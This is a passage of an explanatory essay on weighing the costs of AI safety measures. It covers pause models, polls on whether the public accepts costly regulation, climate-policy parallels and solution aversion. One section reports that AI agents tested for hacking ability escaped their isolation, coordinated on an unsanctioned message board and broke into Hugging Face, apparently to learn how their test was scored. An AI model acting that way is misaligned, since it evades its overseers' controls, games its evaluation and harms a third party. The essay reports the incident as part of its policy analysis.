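Bostrom thinks a short pause would be most useful once a system is nearly ready to deploy, because researchers could then test the system itself. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but says the analysis does not by itself support any policy. He also says a pause could backfire if development moved to secret projects or less careful countries, or if chips and algorithms kept improving and led to a sudden jump in capabilities after the pause.

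Two other dangers on the list resemble the cry-wolf effect. People might decide that an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. Or they might ignore calls for a pause, see no catastrophe, and stop listening to the people who called for it. Both would increase the harm from a premature warning, though it is hard to say by how much.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that slowing AI should be the main defence. They accept that it can provide valuable time, but expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They favour a range of defences, of which alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) is only one. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm whoever causes it, the most neglected. Some of Shulman and Thornley's measures would build resilience, such as better protective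 equipment and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens. These could reduce the risk even if a rival country ignored a pause.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly models improve. Drug discovery may speed up, for example, while clinical trials still take years. If so, a year without more capable models might delay new cures by much less than a year, and a pause would lead to fewer deaths than Bostrom's model implies. Kapoor and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and they object to protecting the status quo for its own sake, as when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

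### Which numbers are in dispute

The table sets out what each work assumes about the four inputs to the cost-loss rule.

| Work | Probability | Share of risk removed | Cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 1%, with a range of 0–2% | At most half | Spending on safety | Lives of people alive today |
| Growiec and Prettner | About 1% or more | All of it | Consumption given up every year | Future consumption in a very rich economy |
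| Shulman and Thornley | 1.85% a decade from three dangers | At least 5% | Under $400 billion | American lives |
| Bostrom | 1% to 99% | Depends on the pace of safety research | Deaths and lost benefits during a delay | Remaining lives, possibly 1,400 years each |
| Kapoor and colleagues | No figure | More from a mix of defences than from slowing AI alone | Benefits lost by resisting change | No figure |

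The size of the loss depends partly on whose losses are counted. Shulman and Thornley note that a $1 trillion measure that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. As with the orchard owners, a government that declines to pay for it alone may be following the cost-loss rule correctly even though the world is responding too little. Counting future generations could raise the loss so far that almost any effective measure would be worth taking, but Shulman and Thornley reject that as a basis for policy because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

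The evidence is weakest for the share of risk removed. Jones assumes a wide range of values, Shulman and Thornley rely on judgement, and the productivity of safety research is an assumption in the models of a pause. Measures also overlap. In one of Shulman and Thornley's examples, safer laboratory research and an early-warning system would each halve a 1% risk from engineered diseases. The first adopted removes half a percentage point, but the second removes only a quarter because less risk is left. The p in the rule should therefore be the risk that remains after other measures are in place.

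In public, people disagree most about how likely disaster is, but that disagreement affects fewer decisions than the debate suggests. According to Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. For them, a pause that costs half a year's output is worthwhile even if it removes only 2% of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 5% should support the same pause only if it removes at least 20% of that risk. People with either estimate should support the rule that costs 2% of a year's output and removes a tenth of the risk.

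## What the public and governments accept when AI safety measures carry a cost

A safety rule for AI can pass the cost-loss test and still fail because voters won't accept what they would have to give up for it. Polls regularly find that most people want governments to regulate AI, but respondents give up nothing by saying so. Some researchers have asked whether people still support regulation when it has a drawback, such as slower innovation or a lost lead over China. Others have studied climate policy, where people can often see what the remedies cost.

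### Safety or innovation

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report an experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, each person made nine choices, each between two hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Three choices concerned the workplace, three policing and three warfare. Each proposal was meant to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". The proposals also varied in whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

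People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. That figure understates the preference, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs. In the other pairs, people must have chosen safety about 60% of the time. The preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China, it was too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

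However, people who picked a safety proposal did not know how much innovation it would prevent, or whether it would prevent any. They also rated the innovation proposals above the midpoint of a seven-point scale on average, so many of them probably wanted both. Their choices show which purpose they preferred regulation to serve, but not what they would give up for it.

People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly. This fits the cost-loss rule, but the experiment cannot show whether their preference was as strong as the rule requires.

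### Falling behind China

In March 2025, Change Research, an American polling company, surveyed 2,299 registered voters about AI regulation. *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that 62% wanted strict government rules "to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation". Only 20% preferred fewer rules, even if this increased the risk from AI.

In April 2026, the company asked voters about a sharper trade-off, in which stricter AI rules might mean the United States loses its lead in AI to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed wanted stricter rules even then. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats and independents, but more of them favoured the rules than opposed them. To learn how much mentioning China reduced support, the company would have to ask a matched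 group the same question without mentioning China.

Many people may not see slower AI as a loss. In the company's February 2026 survey of 1,741 voters, 70% expected AI to make their lives somewhat or very different within five years, and more of them expected a change for the worse than for the better. Someone who thinks AI will make life worse gives up nothing by voting to slow it down. Losing the lead over China is a better test of what voters will give up for safety. Most voters in the March 2025 survey also wanted the United States to keep its lead and to slow China's progress, so they were choosing between two things they valued.

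### Support for a halt depends on the alternative

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that describes its polling as independent research, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It recruited them from online opt-in panels and asked them to choose between pairs of policies. One policy, mandatory standards, would require companies to build in guardrails against extreme risks, such as the use of AI to make bioweapons. Another would temporarily ban systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Under the "no regulation" option, users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.

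| Policy | Alternative | Chose the policy | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | Mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with guardrails | 38% | 47% |

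An advocacy group has an interest in high numbers, and the wording of a question can favour one side, so the differences between rows are more informative than any single figure. For example, support for the same temporary ban fell from 63% to 21% when voters could choose mandatory standards instead.

*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 64% of 2,000 American adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, also campaigns for stricter control of AI. The figure is close to the 63% in the second row, and it may depend just as heavily on what people think would happen without a pause.

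In the June survey, 82% of voters also agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, so at least 61% must have agreed with that statement but not chosen the ban when standards were also an option. They may have been reluctant to make sacrifices for what they said they wanted, but their choice could also have been well reasoned. A ban is worth adopting only for the risk that less restrictive measures leave behind. The standards option came with a promise of guardrails against the worst dangers, so anyone who believed that promise had little reason to want a ban as well.

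Support for a ban over no regulation has grown. In January 2025, 48% of the institute's respondents chose the ban and 18% chose no regulation, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. By June 2026, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. If the two questions were worded alike, nearly all of the ban's 15-point gain came from a drop in the share of respondents who were unsure.

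### A price for each person

None of these pollsters told people what regulation would cost them personally. The cheap rule in the previous section's example costs 2% of a year's output, or about $1,800 per person in the United States. A pollster could ask people whether they would accept a tax or price rise of that size, or whether they would give up an AI service they already use.

Economists' figures for willingness to pay do not fill this gap. Jones calculated the $100,000-per-person figure in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* without asking anyone whether they would pay it.

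Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, planned to show 1,500 American adults a choice between human decision-makers and an AI system that would either control weapons or act as a judge. Some questions measure how much better the AI would have to be before a participant accepted it, and others measure how much cheaper. A person who turns down an AI judge that would cut costs by half is willing to forgo that saving, which is a response cost.

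Participants can also give up real money to change a donation. Chan and Kurtis set aside $100 for an organisation that campaigns against the AI in question, and each participant can double the donation, cancel it or leave it at $100. Only those who leave it at $100 receive a 75-cent bonus.

The average sacrifice is tiny, though, because Chan and Kurtis carry out the choice of only one randomly chosen participant. Doubling the donation costs each of the 1,500 participants an average of a twentieth of a cent. Their May 2026 registration describes the design but reports no results. The study concerns opposition to AI weapons and AI judges, which people may reject on moral grounds even if they consider them safe.

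Some evidence suggests that support for regulation drops when people think about what AI could do for them. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), some of the 2,142 American participants saw a positive message about AI's effects on the environment, which lowered their support for regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, voters aged 18 to 34 were more excited about AI than voters overall, and fewer of them preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review (50%, compared with 65% of all voters).

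### What happens when the remedy has a visible price

Polls measure preference, not compliance, since a person who tells a pollster that AI needs strict rules has not yet acted on that view. The case for expecting too little response rests on what happens in other fields when people learn what a measure will cost them.

Umeå University's *Political distrust a major barrier to climate action* describes an analysis of surveys in 23 European countries. Three quarters of Europeans believed in climate change and its dangers, but only about a third supported higher taxes on fossil fuels. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 84% of voters agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. If the ratio of tax support to concern were the same for AI, about 37% of voters would support an AI tax. This figure is not a forecast, and fuel taxes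 may be unusually unpopular, but it shows how far support for a tax could fall below concern about the risk.

The University of Gothenburg's *Higher energy prices reduce support for climate policy* surveyed 4,000 Swedish households near a border between two electricity pricing zones. It found that exposure to doubled electricity prices raised opposition to fuel taxes by 20% and led many people to exaggerate how costly and unfair those taxes were. An energy crisis, rather than a climate measure, had raised the electricity prices.

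Messages meant to change people's minds may not increase the effort they make. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024) describes a trial of 11 interventions with 59,440 people in 63 countries. The researchers measured climate beliefs, support for policies, willingness to share information, and performance on a laborious task that led to tree planting. No intervention increased the effort people put into the task, and several reduced it.

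These results make it likely that support for AI regulation would fall once people felt its cost, but they do not show that it would fall too far. A person who opposes a fuel tax may prefer another way of cutting emissions or doubt that the government would spend the money well.

The second reason seems to be common. Uppsala University's *Trust more important than cost in climate policy* (2025) reports a survey of more than 6,000 people in four European countries. People who trusted politicians less were less willing to accept policies that would cost them personally, especially taxes, and more likely to overestimate those costs. Lundgren and Tallberg, however, found that trust in government did not predict whether people wanted AI regulation. But they asked only whether AI "requires regulation", without mentioning a cost, so trust might still matter once a government asks people to pay.

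### Who pays and who decides

The opposing view is that the public already accepts costly measures and that the shortfall arises elsewhere. One argument for this view is that a voter who supports a mandatory rule, unlike an owner in the orchard game, agrees to pay only if everyone else does too. People can sincerely want a law that makes everyone contribute and still refuse to contribute without one.

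The first costs of most AI rules would also fall on a few companies. Those companies might later raise prices or delay products, but consumers would struggle to connect this with a particular safety rule. Politicians could therefore make testing mandatory without provoking the kind of resistance that fuel taxes do. If a pause deprived people of better medicines or cheaper services, the loss would be harder to hide, and support for a pause is less secure.

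Governments have often chosen less regulation than their citizens say they want. The University of Amsterdam's *There is a mismatch between what governments decide on AI regulation* (2025) concludes from a survey in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States that citizens generally do not favour the deregulation their governments are pursuing. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports that the British government has slowed its work on safeguards for the most advanced models while helping businesses test products under regulatory exemptions.

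The people who make these decisions may weigh safety and innovation differently from the general public. Lundgren and Tallberg looked separately at "elite" respondents, who were highly educated, had high incomes, and worked in managerial or professional jobs. This group also preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than other respondents. Officials and executives mostly come from such backgrounds, though a survey of well-paid professionals is only a rough guide to what ministers think.

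Americans also care who judges whether a model is safe. Verasight, a polling company, surveyed more than 1,600 people and found that they trusted the government twice as much as the AI company Anthropic to make that judgment. Only 9% thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were genuine.

Majority support may still have little effect if few people act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about human extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between the danger and their own lives. Writing to a legislator or changing one's vote takes time and attention, so the public does face a small response cost. A politician who sees 78% support in a poll but receives no messages from voters may reasonably conclude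 that it is safe to ignore that support.

Public resistance is a poor explanation for the lack of mandatory testing in the United States, since the surveys indicate that large majorities of both parties support testing and would hardly notice the cost. The surveys provide much less evidence about a pause, because nobody has yet asked people to pay for one.

### Doubting a danger because of its remedy

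A costly remedy might also affect what people believe about the danger. Campbell and Kay (2014) proposed in *Solution Aversion* that people deny a problem partly because they dislike the solutions they associate with it.

Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes an experiment in which Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, then evaluated a policy response. When the policy was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, 22% of Republicans said they believed temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% when the policy relied on the free market, such as innovative green technology. Democrats' beliefs were the same either way. In another study, people who favoured gun control played down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser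 gun laws.

In the cost-loss rule, this would make p depend on C. Suppose someone thinks an AI catastrophe is 8% likely and is considering the pause from the previous section that removes a fifth of the risk. That pause is worthwhile if the catastrophe is more than 5% likely. If dislike of the pause lowers their estimate to 4%, they will reject it. A researcher who then asked for their estimate would find that the decision followed the cost-loss rule exactly, even though the cost had affected both the threshold and the estimate. Detection experiments have shown a similar effect on a small scale, with payoffs influencing how confident participants were in what they had seen.

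The original experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each, so the two percentages for Republicans probably come from a few dozen people per group. Later studies have given mixed results. In *The impact of politicized and costly climate policies on trust*, Carlsson, Kataria and Lampi varied the financial cost of a climate policy. A higher cost substantially reduced support for the policy but had no significant effect on trust in the scientific information. Linking the policy to a political party reduced that trust, whichever party it was.

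Agneman, Henriks and colleagues (2024), in *On the nexus between material and ideological determinants of climate policy support*, told 1,597 Swedish adults that four climate policies would raise their living costs by randomly chosen amounts. Higher costs reduced support among right-leaning participants but not among left-leaning ones. Right-leaning participants also said they worried less about the climate when costs were high, as Henriks explains in *Left and right's climate support affected differently by cost increase*. That result comes from an exploratory analysis and concerns worry, which is not quite the same as perceived likelihood.

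These findings are consistent with each other if people adjust their beliefs mainly to protect their politics. Campbell and Kay changed how well the remedy suited Republican ideology, but not necessarily its cost, since green technology may be no cheaper than a carbon tax. Carlsson and colleagues changed only the price and found no effect on belief. The Swedish participants who became less worried were those already inclined to oppose the policies.

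No published study appears to have tested solution aversion with AI. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how risky AI was before showing them any proposals, so the proposals could not have influenced the answers. For now, political ideology is less likely to produce solution aversion over AI than over climate policy. Left-right ideology did not predict support for regulation in the seven-country survey, and 83% of American Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, compared with 88% of Democrats. This could change if one party adopted AI regulation as its cause.

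Researchers could easily test this idea by giving all participants the same expert estimate of the risk, telling half of them that the remedy is outside testing and the other half that it is a long pause, and then asking how likely they think a catastrophe is.

### Responses to the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reconstructed the events in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

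The table shows the status of the main American and European measures in early December 2026. Reuters reported the details of the White House accord in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Transformer compared the three proposals in Congress in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and The National Law Review covered the European changes in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

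| Measure | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies form safety teams and hire outside auditors | Voluntary, due by 31 December |
| FRONTIER Act | A regulator that can block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | A similar regulator, and approval before the release of an advanced model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | A similar regulator, evaluators inside companies, developer liability, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
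| EU duties for high-risk systems | Legal requirements under the AI Act | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

The cheapest measure, hiring an auditor, came first. Companies that spend billions on computing can easily afford one, and they signed the accord in September, about two months after the break-in. The power to limit the growth of capabilities, probably the most expensive measure in the table, exists only in a draft with one Republican backer.

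This order does not show that governments were unwilling to bear the cost. Congress seldom passes a major law within five months, even one that would cost little. A government that followed the cost-loss rule would also start with low-cost measures. The accord would be a poor response if the auditors achieved little and their presence made stronger rules seem unnecessary, but it is too early to know.

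The European postponement is not a response to the break-in either, since it took effect on 27 July and lawmakers must have negotiated it earlier. It suggests that cost matters, because the same amendment delayed much broader duties while adding a narrow ban, from December 2026, on apps that create fake nude images.

### Lobbying, rivalry and disagreement

The policies in the table have no official estimates of risk, cost and effect, so they cannot by themselves show under-response. Other explanations fit them at least as well.

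The Future of Life Institute accuses many leading AI companies, its opponents in this debate, of actively hampering meaningful safeguards. A company can judge the danger correctly and still have reason to lobby against a safety rule. The low-cost rule in the previous section is worth its cost to society when the probability of catastrophe is above 0.4%. For a company that bears the whole cost but only a hundredth of the loss, the threshold is 40%. Between those two probabilities, the company can follow the cost-loss rule and still oppose a measure that would benefit almost everyone else.

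Companies do sometimes accept large costs for safety. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model only to a vetted group of organisations, presumably losing sales, because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software. But the restriction was fairly short, since in June the company released a model of the same class for general use with added safeguards. Customers could also easily have blamed Anthropic for any damage. The short restriction and the risk of blame both bring a company's threshold for acting closer to society's.

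Competition between states can also produce too little protection, for the same reason that a single orchard owner gains little from paying. President Trump and Senator Ted Cruz have argued that regulation could make the United States lose its technological lead. International rules would solve this problem, and people in five of the seven countries in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment favoured them. The exceptions were the two leading AI powers. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference.

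Rivalry explains why there is no pause in AI development better than it explains why audits are not mandatory, since mandatory audits would hardly slow anyone down. The rivalry argument also has less support among voters than among politicians, if Swartz's respondents meant what they said about China.

Some of the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks opposing views of AI risk into chains of reasoning. One argument is that developers cannot learn to control AI by trial and error, because the first failure may be fatal. Another is that a century of films and novels about robots has conditioned people to fear a takeover. Some speakers also think that researchers and institutions deny the risks because the risks unsettle them, and one thinks that warnings of extinction come from prominent men anxious about losing their status as the cleverest people around.

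When a safety rule costs little, disagreement about whether it works matters more than disagreement about the probability of catastrophe. An official who thinks outside audits will mostly create paperwork can sensibly reject them even at a 30% risk of catastrophe. Someone who expects the same audits to remove a tenth of the risk will think the official is rejecting a worthwhile measure because of its cost.
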